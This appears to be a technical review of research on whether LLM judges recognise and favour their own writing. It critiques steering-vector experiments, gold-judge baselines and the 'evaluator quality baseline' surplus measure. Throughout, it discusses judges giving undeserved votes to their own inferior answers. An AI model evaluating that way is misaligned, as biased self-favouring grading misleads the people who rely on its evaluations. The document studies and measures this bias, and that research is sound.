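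Steering only the summary made the model disclaim its own text whether the direction was added or subtracted, probably because any large disturbance makes the text look foreign. Steering with a random direction of the same size would test this, but G. does not report doing so. In the smaller Llama 3, by contrast, coloring a text by adding the authorship vector made the model more likely to claim it, and subtracting the vector made it less likely to. The two directions evidently have different effects, and only the authorship vector can make a particular text seem more like the model's own.

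G. suspects that the entropy direction affects an expectation that the model builds from the context and uses to judge the text. When G. kept only the part of the direction related to a running average of past entropy, about 90 percent of the steering effect remained. However, no entropy or surprise measure that G. read from the activations correlated above about 0.6 with the model's authorship answers. G. concludes that several partly redundant signals contribute to the judgment.

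Low entropy can't be the only signal behind the model's judgments of authorship. The model's entropy was very low on well-known passages, such as the Declaration of Independence, yet it almost never labeled them as its own writing.

### What counts as "me"?

In the main part of the study, G. had the same Llama model summarize 30 news articles in each of 22 roles, from librarian to pirate, and then asked it, in its usual assistant role, whether it had written the summaries. In an initial test, it gave "Me" a probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summaries but 0.05 for the pirate's. It was also confident that it had written summaries that the base model had produced.

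G. therefore describes the ability as recognition of the Assistant, the character that post-training gives to a chat model. This fits the smaller Llama's vector, which has cheerful, conversational texts at its positive end. The description also makes a common cause of self-recognition and self-preference more plausible. A judge that labels as its own any text that sounds like a good assistant could prefer the same texts because they sound that way, without first identifying who wrote them.

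G. builds on an earlier study, *From Simulation to Enaction*, which G. wrote with Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic. That study found that models make more certain predictions when reading their own text. The main evidence is a comparison of five chat models, each of which read all five models' answers to the same 20 open-ended questions. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference, and in a comparison of model sizes the effect was close to zero for the smallest chat models, which had about 2 billion parameters.

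A separate experiment, with eight pairs of prompts, tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could report that someone else had written the start of its answer. The prompt might ask it to think of a food, while the researchers supplied an opening about haggis. They then replaced the model's stored activations for the prompt with those from a prompt that had asked about haggis. For five topics on which the model had reliably noticed the inserted opening, the probability of it reporting the insertion was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the replacement. Afterwards, it was 0.16 for one topic and below 0.01 for the other four.

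The researchers split this change into a part along the directions for entropy and surprise and a remainder. The part along those directions had no effect on the model's report, and the remainder reproduced the whole effect. The explicit judgment in this task therefore did not depend on entropy, although in the later study, steering along an entropy direction shifted almost every authorship claim.

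The difference between the tasks may explain this. A model that has just answered a prompt can compare the answer with what it was about to write, but a judge reading a finished summary has no such plan to compare it with. The later experiment is closer to what LLM judges do. But steering along an entropy direction needn't make a judge more or less certain. In the earlier study, one such direction changed the entropy of the model's predictions by only 0.04 nats in tests on eight chat prompts, whereas a causal direction should have changed it by about 0.93. G. does not report how the direction in the later study affects unrelated questions, so it is unclear how specific its effect on authorship is.

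## Does steering link recognition to preference?

Ackerman and Panickssery found a vector that makes Llama 3 claim or deny writing a text. To test whether recognition affects preference, an experimenter could add this vector to the model's activations for one of two summaries and ask which summary is better. The text would stay the same, and ideally the only change would be whether the model recognizes it as its own. The experimenter could also remove the vector from a judge that favors its own text, to see whether that bias depends on recognition.

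As of October 2026, no published study appears to have done either, or compared the directions for authorship and preference inside one model. Ackerman and Panickssery steered authorship judgments but not preferences. St. Amand and colleagues trained models on self-recognition and measured preference, but did not examine activations.

Two other experiments come close to testing this link, but neither measured preference. Ardoin and colleagues steered a model with a random vector while it was writing, which left a fingerprint in the text that a detector could find in a model's activations with over 98 percent accuracy. Such a fingerprint would be useful for testing preference because it marks authorship without any obvious connection to quality. G. changed which texts Llama 3.1 70B claimed by giving it a role. As a pirate, the model gave "Me" an average probability of 0.97 for summaries it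 had written as a dragon, but as a dragon it gave only 0.30 for the pirate's summaries.

Researchers have instead steered preference itself, in two connected projects.

### The first preference vector

*Breaking the Mirror* began with a 2025 hackathon project by four of its six researchers. For each of 1,000 news articles, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to choose between its own summary and one by another author. They showed each pair in both orders and selected the cases in which Llama confidently made the same choice both times.

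Llama chose its own summary over GPT-3.5's 77.5 percent of the time. The researchers considered this disproportionate because Llama scored slightly lower than GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. But MMLU scores are weak evidence of which model writes better summaries, so Llama's summary may have been better in some of those cases.

To build the vectors, the researchers took Llama's average activations when it chose its own summary and subtracted its average activations when it chose the other summary. They did this at each of the last ten token positions in all 32 layers, which gave 320 vectors. They then removed the part associated with answer words such as "A", "Yes" and "my", as Ackerman and Panickssery had done.

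Four vectors, from layers 12, 14, 15 and 16, looked promising. Adding any of them increased self-preference, but only the layer-12 vector also reduced it when subtracted. At a strength of 18, adding this vector made Llama switch to its own summary in about 85 percent of the pairs in which it had preferred GPT-3.5's. Subtracting it removed only about 26 percent of the choices that the researchers counted as biased.

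The difference could arise even if the vector is no better at creating bias than at removing it. A choice flips only when its probability crosses 0.5, so the flip rate also depends on the probability before steering. A shift of 2 in log-odds would flip a choice made with a probability of 0.80 (log-odds of 1.39) but not one made with 0.95 (2.94). If Llama's choices of its own summary had higher probabilities, the same shift would flip fewer of them. The researchers also picked this vector out of 320 because it worked well, which tends to exaggerate an effect unless the final test uses new pairs.

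They listed several tests that they had not yet done:

- steering on unrelated tasks, to see whether the vector affects only self-preference;
- projecting the vector out, to see whether the unsteered model uses it;
- checking that steering does not damage the model's reasoning or the quality of its output;
- comparing steering with fine-tuning;
- trying other model architectures;
- exploring how self-preference relates to self-recognition.

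*Breaking the Mirror* later added the comparison with fine-tuning and a check on whether steering turns good judgments into bad ones. It does not report steering on unrelated tasks, projecting out the steering direction, or measuring recognition.

### Separating deserved votes from undeserved ones

*Breaking the Mirror* again used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the judge and GPT-3.5 as the other author, this time with one-sentence summaries of XSUM articles. It judged quality by the majority vote of three "gold judges" from other model families (Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). It classed Llama's votes for its own summary as legitimate self-preference when the gold judges' majority agreed and as illegitimate self-preference when it didn't. A third class, unbiased agreement, covers cases where Llama and the gold judges both preferred GPT-3.5's summary.

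In a fourth case, Llama votes for GPT-3.5's summary although the gold judges prefer Llama's. The researchers did not analyze such votes, but steering can create them by flipping legitimate votes for Llama's own summary.

One version of the prompt hid who had written each summary, and another labeled them as Llama's response and the other model's. For each version, the researchers built one vector by contrast and one by optimization. The contrast vector is the average activation in cases with unbiased answers minus the average in cases with biased ones. For the optimized vector, the researchers started from the biased votes of which Llama was most confident and adjusted the vector to reduce

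loss = −log p(answer for GPT-3.5's summary) − log[1 − p(answer for Llama's summary)]

If the two answers' probabilities sum to 1, the loss is −2 log p(answer for GPT-3.5's summary). It is 4.6 when that probability is 0.1 and 0.2 when it is 0.9, so training rewarded the vector for increasing votes for GPT-3.5's summary. The training included no cases in which Llama's summary deserved to win, so the loss never penalized the vector for removing those votes.

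The researchers also fine-tuned Llama on the gold judges' choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one answer over another. The published flip rates imply the following vote shares for GPT-3.5's summary:

| Intervention | Illegitimate self-preference | Unbiased agreement | Legitimate self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Contrast vector, authorship shown | 97% | 80% | 93% |
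| Contrast vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 77% | 87% |
| Optimized vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 50% | 47% |
| DPO | 49% | 92% | 11% |
| Ideal judge, by the gold standard | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Two other published rows make little sense as flip rates. One is for a prompt that warned Llama about self-preference. The table gives 0.00 for illegitimate self-preference, 0.88 for unbiased agreement and 1.00 for legitimate self-preference. The caption describes all the figures as flip rates, but the text defines stability as the share of correct votes that the judge keeps. If all three figures were flip rates, the warning would have left every bad vote in place and reversed nearly every good one. If the last two are the shares kept, the warning did very little, which is far more believable.

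The row for the optimized vector with authorship shown (0.23, 0.83 and 0.78) has the same problem and probably the same explanation. With authorship hidden, the optimized vector changed about half the correct votes, whichever way the figure is read. The contrast figures do seem to be flip rates, since the researchers describe them as high for legitimate self-preference and low for unbiased agreement.

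### A judge that votes for the other model

The contrast vectors flipped 97 percent of the illegitimate votes, but also 87 to 93 percent of the legitimate ones. They flipped only 20 to 23 percent of the votes that Llama had already given to GPT-3.5. The steered judge therefore mostly chose GPT-3.5's summary, whether or not it was better.

In a hypothetical set of 300 pairs, 100 from each class, unsteered Llama would agree with the gold judges on 200. With the contrast vector and hidden authorship, it would agree on 97 + 77 + 13 = 187. A judge that always voted for GPT-3.5 would agree on 200. The DPO model would agree on 49 + 92 + 89 = 230, but the researchers trained it on all the examples in these classes, so it may do worse on new ones. Steering outperformed DPO only at flipping illegitimate votes.

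*Breaking the Mirror* also reports that steering moved Llama's average probability of choosing its own summary toward the rate at which the gold judges chose it. This is a weak test, because a judge can have the right average and still be wrong about every pair. For example, if the gold judges prefer Llama's summary in 50 of 100 pairs and the steered judge chooses it only in the other 50, both rates are 50%.

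*Breaking the Mirror* describes the effect on good votes as "a countervailing instability" in its abstract, and suggests that self-preference may involve several directions or may not correspond to a direction at all. But the contrast results have a simpler explanation. Llama votes for its own summary in both legitimate and illegitimate cases, which differ only in the gold judges' verdict. A vector that pushes votes toward GPT-3.5's summary should therefore flip both kinds of vote and leave most votes for GPT-3.5 unchanged.

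### What might the vector represent?

The vector could represent a distinction between self and other, so that steering turns the judge away from whichever text it identifies as its own. The result with hidden authorship gives this some support. The researchers added the same vector for every pair, so the vector carried no information about which summary was Llama's. If Llama still moved its votes to GPT-3.5's summary wherever it appeared, Llama must have been able to distinguish the two summaries.

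Llama could have distinguished its answers from GPT-3.5's by style without representing either as its own. Because GPT-3.5 was the only alternative author, steering Llama toward "the other model" would have the same effect here as steering it toward GPT-3.5's style. Żatuchin, summarizing research on self-preference, calls the effect "largely style-carried" and cites an experiment in which rewriting both answers in the same style reduced it by a third to a half.

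Testing the vector on Llama's choices between summaries by GPT-3.5 and Claude would help show whether it represents style or the distinction between self and other. A style vector should still move Llama's votes toward GPT-3.5, but a self-other vector should have no consistent effect, since Llama wrote neither summary. *Breaking the Mirror* reports no such test. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* includes a similar control, comparing how judges respond to edited texts when one of the answers is their own and when both come from other models.

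Another possibility is that the vector mainly represents the answer. The published prompt for shown authorship has Llama respond "Mine" or "Other", and a vector built from activations around the end of the prompt could simply favor the word "Other". The sample responses use "1" and "2" instead, but all three samples list Llama's summary first. With that order, a vector that favors the answer "2" can't be distinguished from one that favors GPT-3.5's summary.

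The researchers tested the judge in both orders and discarded votes that depended on position, but they don't say whether they tested the steered judge in both orders. They acknowledge that order bias was a major confounder, especially for the contrast vectors.

Comparing the two projects adds to this concern. In the hackathon project, the researchers removed the part of each vector associated with answer words. Subtracting what remained at layers 14 to 16 did not reduce self-preference, and they report no test of the vectors with that part left in. *Breaking the Mirror* describes no such removal, and its vectors from the same part of the model worked extremely well. The answer-word part may have produced some of that effect, although the projects also used different summaries, steering strengths and ways of grouping cases.

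### Why success at steering can't identify the cause

Even a vector that worked perfectly wouldn't settle whether recognition causes preference, because the researchers built their vectors from the outcomes they wanted to explain. A judge might be unable to recognize its own writing but prefer long summaries, and its own summaries might usually be longer. If an experimenter took the difference between the judge's average activations when it chose its own summary and when it chose the other one, the resulting vector would reflect the judge's preference for length, its decision to choose a particular text, or both.

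Steering against this vector would make the judge choose the shorter summary, which usually belongs to the other model. Self-preference would disappear and the flip rate would be high, just as if the judge had favored its own text because it recognized the text as its own. The optimized vector is even less informative about causes, because its training specified only which answer the judge should give.

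An authorship vector, by contrast, comes from the model's answers about who wrote a text, so its construction does not guarantee an effect on preference.

Preference vectors could still help if researchers applied them while asking the judge who wrote each text. If a vector changed the judge's votes but not its answers about authorship, it would be acting on preference without going through recognition, so the bias could at least be changed separately. If the vector changed both, the result would be harder to interpret, because a judge may say it wrote the text it prefers. Neither project reports this measurement.

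### How specific does a vector have to be?

Neither project on self-preference reports the usual control, which is steering with a random vector of the same size. This control matters because a random vector can change a model's behavior by itself. In *As a Language Model*, a random vector reduced Qwen's statements about being only a language model by 25 percentage points, though it had no such effect in Llama and Gemma.

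A vector can pass this control without being specific to one bias. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li, et al., 2026) studied seven other biases in LLM judges, such as lowering an answer's score after reading that most reviewers found it unhelpful. The study steered Llama-3.1-8B along a direction for each of three biases. Adding the direction reproduced biased scores on clean inputs, and subtracting it restored nearly normal scores on biased ones. Random directions of the same size had much smaller effects.

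They then replaced each vector with one built for a different bias, at the same layer and strength. The wrong vector still produced 40 to 50 percent of the right one's effect. With only a random control, they could easily have mistaken it for the right one. A self-preference vector should therefore also be compared with vectors for length, style and general quality.

Xu and colleagues took two further precautions that would have been useful in *Breaking the Mirror*. They limited steering strength so that at least 93 percent of the judge's outputs remained valid and its ranking of the answers did not change too much. Such a limit could exclude steering that simply reverses most of the judge's good votes. They also built vectors from some examples and tested them on others, and the vectors kept at least 80 percent of their power to reduce bias. *Breaking the Mirror* describes no separate test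 set for its vectors.

Even with these controls, Xu and colleagues claim only that their directions are sufficient to change the scores, not that an unsteered judge produces biased scores through the same mechanism.

### Comparing authorship and preference in one model

The simplest first step toward joining the two lines of research would be to build both vectors in the same model and measure the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) uses this method at every layer to compare the direction for a model's harmful behavior with the direction for its reports about itself.

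The cosine between the authorship and preference vectors would need careful interpretation. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions at each layer, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore be very unlikely to arise by chance, but the two vectors would still point in largely different directions. Xu and colleagues found that two families of methods for estimating the same bias direction produced vectors with a cosine of only 0.55 to 0.65. An authorship vector and a preference vector with a cosine of 0.6 might therefore be about as similar as two estimates of the same direction.

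An experimenter could then split the preference vector into a part along the authorship vector and a remainder. If both have length 1 and their cosine is c, then

preference vector = c × authorship vector + √(1 − c²) × remainder

With a cosine of 0.6, the part of the preference vector along the authorship direction has 0.6 times the vector's length, and the remainder has 0.8 times its length. Steering with each part separately, at equal strength, would show which one changes the judge's votes. If only the remainder changed them, the preference vector's effect would depend little on the authorship direction. If only the authorship part changed them, there would be reason to suspect a link between recognition and preference, though that part could still represent a general sense that a text is good, which the existing authorship vector may also encode.

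Adding the authorship vector to a text has the same weakness. Removing the vector would be more informative if the experimenter also tested pairs of summaries written by two other models. If recognition causes the bias, removal should make the judge vote less often for its own summaries, including ones that did not deserve to win, without changing its choices between the other models' summaries. If the vector mainly tracks quality, those choices should get worse too.

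A negative result would be harder to interpret, because if removing the vector leaves most of a judge's recognition in place, its preference might persist for that reason alone. When Ackerman and Panickssery removed their vector from the texts, the probability that Llama 3 assigned to the correct answer fell in only slightly more than half of the trials.

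## Is the bias that these experiments move a preference for self or an error about quality?

A judge may favor its own answers because they are better, or because it fails to detect that they are worse. A model that computes 7 × 8 as 54 will write 54 and will also mark 54 as correct in anyone else's answer. If it votes for its own wrong answer, the cause is the arithmetic error rather than who wrote the answer.

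If most measured self-preference comes from errors about quality, experiments that raise or lower it may reveal little about whether judges prefer their own text because it is theirs. Researchers have tried several ways to separate such errors from a preference for self.

### Human ratings

Panickssery and colleagues hired 20 annotators in the United States, all with bachelor's degrees in the humanities, to compare the three models' summaries, and collected 300 judgments for each pair of models. The annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57 percent of the time and to Llama 2's 63 percent, and they preferred GPT-3.5's to Llama 2's 58 percent. GPT-4's self-preference scores of 0.705 and 0.912 were much higher, so the researchers concluded that its preference was out of proportion to the difference in quality.

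That may be right, but the figures aren't directly comparable. GPT-4's scores include comparisons with human-written summaries, which the annotators did not rate. A win rate near 50 percent can also mean that the annotators found the better summary hard to identify. If GPT-4's summary is better in a share s of the pairs, and an annotator picks the better summary with probability q, then

win rate = s × q + (1 − s) × (1 − q)

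With s = 0.9 and q = 0.59, the win rate is 0.57. So GPT-4 could have written the better summary in nine pairs out of ten, and a more discerning judge would have been right to choose it that often. The rate at which annotators agreed with one another would help to estimate q, but Panickssery and colleagues don't report it.

They also point out that when two models judge each other's summaries, their self-preference scores add up to more than 1. This check is useful because it needs no outside standard. If both judges rated quality the same way, the scores would add up to exactly 1, however good either model was. The researchers infer that each model prefers its own summary for some articles. That doesn't strictly follow from averaged probabilities, since scores of 0.9 and 0.4 also add up to more than 1, even though the second judge prefers the first model's text. Two models with different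 ideas of a good summary would produce the same result if each wrote to its own standard.

### Verifiable answers and gold judges

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated judges' deserved votes for their own answers from undeserved ones by using tasks whose answers a program can check. Stronger models showed more self-preference, but much of it was for answers that were better. Harmful self-preference, meaning a vote for the judge's own incorrect answer, persisted especially on questions where the judge performed poorly.

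The judge with the faulty multiplication would show exactly this pattern, so checking the answers identifies the undeserved votes but doesn't explain them. It also can't determine which of two correct answers is more helpful, or which of two accurate summaries is better.

For open-ended tasks, the standard can be a panel of gold judges like the one in *Breaking the Mirror*. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, took the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 and defined

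bias = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold judges' win rate for the same answers

When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it slightly underrated its own by the gold judges' measure. Qwen gave its answers a win rate of 52.3 percent, while the gold judges gave them 54.5 percent. Llama gave them only 50.0 percent, so comparing the two models' ratings alone would suggest mild self-preference by Qwen.

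To check the gold judges, Chen and colleagues had people compare 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models. The larger model won 66 percent of the comparisons according to the gold judges and 63 percent according to the people, but the judges and the people agreed on only 74 of the 100 pairs. Two raters choosing independently at those rates would agree on about 54. People may therefore have endorsed an individual vote that counts as undeserved.

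The bias score has another weakness, which Roytburg and colleagues bring out by splitting it into two parts. If the judge's answer deserves to win in a share w of pairs, and the judge chooses it with average probability L when it deserves to win and I when it doesn't, then

bias = (1 − w) × I − w × (1 − L)

The first term is the credit the judge gives its own answers when they are worse, and the second is the credit it withholds from them when they are better. With w = 0.6, I = 0.4 and L = 0.7, the bias is 0.16 − 0.18 = −0.02. This judge looks unbiased even though it gives its own answers a 40 percent chance when they are worse.

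A weak judge can also look biased when it is only guessing. Chen and colleagues found a bias of 41.7 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, and 2.1 points in the 14B version, and they recommend larger models as judges. But if the gold judges gave the small model's answers a win rate of 8 percent and the model chose between answers at random, its own answers would win 50 percent of the time, for a measured bias of 42 points.

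### The evaluator quality baseline

Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for this problem that compares how a judge treats its own inferior answer with how it treats another model's inferior answer to the same question.

1. They select questions on which the judge's answer is worse than a rival model's, according to a program or gold judges.
2. For each question, they find substitutes, which are answers by other models that are also worse than the rival's answer.
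3. They ask the judge to choose between its own answer and the rival's, in both orders, and average the probability it gives its own.
4. They do the same with each substitute in place of the judge's own answer.
5. They subtract the second probability from the first, after averaging over the substitutes if there are several.

Writing s(a) for the probability that the judge chooses answer a over the rival's, the result is

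surplus = mean of [s(own answer) − s(substitute)]

A paired t-test then checks whether the surplus is above zero. A judge that is guessing gives both answers about 50 percent and has no surplus.

On AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 39.1 percent. Its surplus was 6.8 points, so it gave other models' inferior answers about 32.3 percent. Most of what looked like self-preference was a general tendency to accept inferior answers, but some of it was specific to Llama's own. (The running text of the paper gives 49 percent and 3.2 points for this case, which matches none of the detailed results.)

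On QuALITY, a long-passage reading comprehension test, the same Llama model gave its own wrong answers 33.5 percent and other models' wrong answers about 41.1 percent, a surplus of −7.6 points. Llama was therefore harder on its own mistakes than on those of other models, although the 33.5 percent alone suggests a bias toward its own answers.

Which judges look biased also depends on the baseline. These results are for Qwen2.5-Instruct judges on AlpacaEval, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the rival. The figures for substitutes are calculated by subtraction.

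| Judge size | Own inferior answers | Substitutes | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | +3.3 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

The smallest judge, which had a bias of 41.7 points by the gold-judge measure, has no surplus. The larger judges accept fewer inferior answers overall but are more lenient with their own. Choosing a larger judge therefore reduces errors but may not reduce self-preference.

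The increase with size could also be partly an artifact, because a substitute only has to lose to the same rival answer, by any margin. A strong judge's own answer may be only slightly worse than the rival, while the substitutes are much worse. Its answer would then deserve more votes than the substitutes.

Roytburg and colleagues report that judges and their substitutes had similar overall win rates. They also repeated the analysis on the math, coding and general-knowledge questions with only the two substitutes closest to the judge in accuracy. The 32B Qwen judge's average surplus fell from 11.6 to 3.9 points, with a standard error of 3.9, and the 72B judge's fell from 12.8 to 7.9.

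They describe the alternative ways of matching as consistent with the main one. That is fair for most judges, but for four of the 11 the surplus changes sign under at least one alternative. Some averages also conflict with the main results. For example, Gemma-2-27B has an average surplus of −6.8 points in this analysis, although its main results on all three sets of questions are positive. The exact size of a strong judge's surplus is therefore uncertain.

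### The summarization experiment again

Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the 2024 summarization test with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning, using GPT-5 to decide which summary was better. When GPT-5 preferred the rival's summary, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own summaries a preference of 46.8 to 50.0 percent and the substitutes' summaries 67 to 70 percent. The surplus was therefore negative for both judges on both news datasets, from −17.8 to −22.8 points.

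The negative surplus doesn't show that GPT-4 dislikes its own summaries. The substitutes came from much newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B for GPT-4. Both judges chose these summaries over the rival's about two-thirds of the time, although GPT-5 ranked them lower. The older judges may have liked something in the newer models' summaries that GPT-5 didn't value, which would make the surplus negative even if they also favored their own.

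GPT-5 isn't a neutral standard either, because it comes from the same developer as both judges. If it shares their preferences, it will count some undeserved votes as deserved. The analysis also uses only 59 to 173 cases for each judge and dataset.

The rerun weakens the original evidence that GPT-4 was biased toward its own writing. But it included none of the fine-tuned judges, so it can't show whether training on authorship created a preference for self.

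### What do the headline percentages mean?

Roytburg and colleagues summarize their findings with four percentages, which they describe differently in different places. The detailed results cover 54 experiments, each with one judge on one dataset, and clarify what most of the percentages mean.

According to the abstract, 51 percent of "examples" in earlier findings remain statistically significant. This matches the 28 of 54 experiments with a significant surplus, so the "examples" are experiments, not individual votes. In the introduction, the share that lose significance is 50 percent, which is roughly the other 26 experiments.

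The introduction also states that 44 percent of experiments should show no bias or a negative one, but in the detailed results the surplus is zero or negative in 21 of 54 (39 percent). The 44 percent may come from an earlier count, because it exactly matches the share of experiments that lose significance when the four on summarization are left out (22 of 50).

The 89.6 percent figure is the average relative reduction across the same 50 experiments. For example, the drop from 39.1 to 6.8 for Llama on AlpacaEval is a reduction of about 83 percent. The introduction correctly describes the 89.6 percent as the average share of measured self-preference that evaluator uncertainty accounts for. The abstract instead connects it to the examples that stay significant, and the lay summary on the conference website treats it as the share of reported cases without true self-preference. The results don't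 support the lay summary, because about half of the experiments still have a significant surplus.

Even the correct version can make the remaining bias sound smaller than it is. Suppose a judge chooses an inferior answer with 50 percent probability when it wrote the answer and 40 percent when another model did. The surplus is 10 points, an 80 percent reduction from 50, but the judge is still a quarter more likely to choose an inferior answer if the answer is its own. Across the 28 experiments with a significant surplus, the reduction averages about 75 percent. The surpluses in those experiments range from 1 point to 23.3 points, with the largest for Llama-3.3-70B on general-knowledge questions.

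### What the baseline can miss

The baseline assumes that self-preference plays no part when a judge reads a substitute. That assumption may fail if recognition causes the bias, because the judge may mistake a substitute written in a similar style for its own text.

Suppose a judge gives any inferior answer a 30 percent chance of winning and adds 15 points when it thinks it wrote the answer. If it attributes 70 percent of its own answers and 50 percent of the substitutes to itself, their average chances will be 40.5 and 37.5 percent. Believing it wrote the answer adds an average of 10.5 points to its own answers and 7.5 to the substitutes, so the surplus is only 3 points. If the judge attributed both to itself equally often, there would be no surplus.

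Roytburg and colleagues tested part of this by excluding substitutes from the judge's own model family. The results barely changed, so it is less likely that similarity within a model family hides a large bias. But chat models from different developers can also write alike, and the Llama model in G.'s experiment claimed to have written many summaries because they sounded like an assistant. Asking the judge who wrote each substitute would show whether it favors the ones it claims as its own.

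Belonging to the judge's model family does seem to matter in other experiments. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges never score their own text, but Żatuchin summarizes its result as an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points for models from the judge's family.

A positive surplus doesn't prove recognition either. A judge finds the reasoning behind its own wrong answer natural, but it may easily see why a substitute is wrong. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues kept only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The 32B Qwen judge's average surplus stayed almost the same, at 11.8 points, and the 72B judge's fell to 7.9. Agreement about the final answer therefore doesn't explain the whole surplus for these judges. They might still prefer their own explanations because the style is familiar or the argument seems convincing, without recognizing the explanations as their own.

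Roytburg and colleagues offer further evidence that uncertainty drives much of the effect. The entropy of a judge's votes on its own inferior answers correlated at 0.85 with the entropy of its votes on substitutes, so judges were about equally unsure in both cases. But entropy doesn't depend on which answer the judge favors. A judge that votes for its own answer with probability 0.8 and for a substitute with probability 0.2 has the same entropy in both cases, even though its own answer gets 60 percentage points more.

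### Pairs of equal quality

Another approach is to compare equally good answers, so that quality gives the judge no reason to prefer either. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, using 20 models and 100 AlpacaEval instructions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points.

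For each judge, the researchers measured how often it chose its own answer in both orders. They subtracted a baseline from pairs of equally good answers by two other models, in which they designated one answer as the target and counted how often the judge chose it in both orders:

self-preference = rate for own answer − rate for the designated answer

Eight judges significantly favored their own answers, nine significantly favored other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference, at 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for other models' answers, at 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229.

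Seven of the 20 judges failed the study's competence test, which required them to choose the clearly better answer at least 80 percent of the time. Among the 13 that passed, six significantly favored themselves, five favored others and two did neither, so the mixed result doesn't come only from poor judges.

The standard of quality is rough, however. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points when they scored the same answer, more than twice the margin for treating two answers as equal. In a test on difficult cases, the automatic classification of pairs as equal or unequal agreed with human experts 79.8 percent of the time. The published results for individual task types also contradict each other, so only the overall results are usable.

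Yang and colleagues argue that subtracting the baseline removes general preferences for style, because a judge that likes long answers should choose them in both kinds of comparison. But in the baseline, either answer in a pair can be the target. If each answer takes a turn as the target, a judge that always chooses the longer one will choose the target half the time, and the same is true for any other preference about style. The baseline therefore corrects for how often position decides the choice but not for style. A judge that likes long answers will still appear to favor itself if it writes long answers, and to favor others if it writes short ones.

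This could explain some of the negative results, including Claude's, without any special attitude toward its own writing.

### Showing the same text to several judges

Comparing judges on the same text avoids the need to decide which text is better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* used this method and found self-preference in judges of medical answers. The quality of the answer is the same for every judge, so writing well doesn't make a model appear biased, and the method can still detect bias in a model whose answers are poor.

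Raw comparisons can mislead even with recent judges. Before Chae and colleagues controlled for quality and the judges' severity, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections of story ideas 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. According to Żatuchin, the controls removed self-preference on three of the four scoring criteria.

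Żatuchin's own re-analysis also has several judges assess the same texts. Each of its five models judged all five models' descriptions against human ones, which gives a five-by-five table of choices for each of three subjects: products, research papers and films. He modeled each cell as

share choosing the model's text = average + writer effect + judge effect + own-model premium

The premium applies only when the judge and the writer are the same model. The writer effect accounts for whatever makes a model's descriptions attractive to every judge, and the judge effect accounts for a judge's general preference for machine-written text. In a complete table, the premium is the average of the five cells in which models judge their own text minus the average of the other 20. For products, this was 78.8 − 77.5 = 1.3 percentage points.

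Across all three subjects, the premium was 1.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin rearranged which judge counted as the author of each set of texts in all 120 possible ways to test whether this could be chance. Seventeen arrangements gave a premium at least as large, for a p-value of 0.14. Treating the 21,828 individual choices as independent would have made the premium look highly significant, but the cells varied about four times as much as they would if the choices were independent.

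The test had a 97 percent chance of detecting a premium of 5 points and an 80 percent chance of detecting one of 3.4 points. Its result is therefore evidence against a large premium in these models, but not against one of 2 or 3 points. The evidence on films is weaker. The estimated premium there was 5.4 points, with a p-value of 0.07, and the test had only a 42 percent chance of detecting a true premium of 5 points.

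In this experiment, judges always chose between a model's text and a human's. If a judge favors any text that sounds like a chat model because it mistakes that text for its own, the writer and judge effects will absorb that preference. The result is evidence against a preference for one's own model in particular, but it can't rule out this broader kind of recognition.

### What did fine-tuning and steering change?

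A judge's total preference for its own text and the surplus can move in opposite directions. When Roytburg and colleagues had five judges reason step by step before voting on general-knowledge questions, illegitimate self-preference rose in four of them, but the surplus fell in all five. For Llama-3.3-70B, illegitimate self-preference rose from 65.4 to 68.2 percent while the surplus fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points. The runs with reasoning covered more cases, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why a change in total preference isn't enough to establish a change in preference for self.

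The 2024 fine-tuning experiment measured total preference. Some of the increase in GPT-3.5 must nevertheless have consisted of undeserved votes, unless its summaries were nearly always better than GPT-4's. After full training on CNN/DailyMail, its preference score against GPT-4 was at least 0.91. If GPT-4's summary was better in half of the pairs, GPT-3.5 must have given its own inferior summaries an average of at least

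(0.91 − 0.5 × 1) / 0.5 = 0.82

We don't know how the trained judge would have treated another model's inferior summary in the same comparison. Training also raised its ratings of GPT-4's summaries relative to human ones, so the other model's summary might have gained votes too, and the surplus could have risen much less than the total.

St. Amand and colleagues also measured only total preference in their experiment. However, a general loss of accuracy would not explain why false authorship labels moved preference toward the models named on them.

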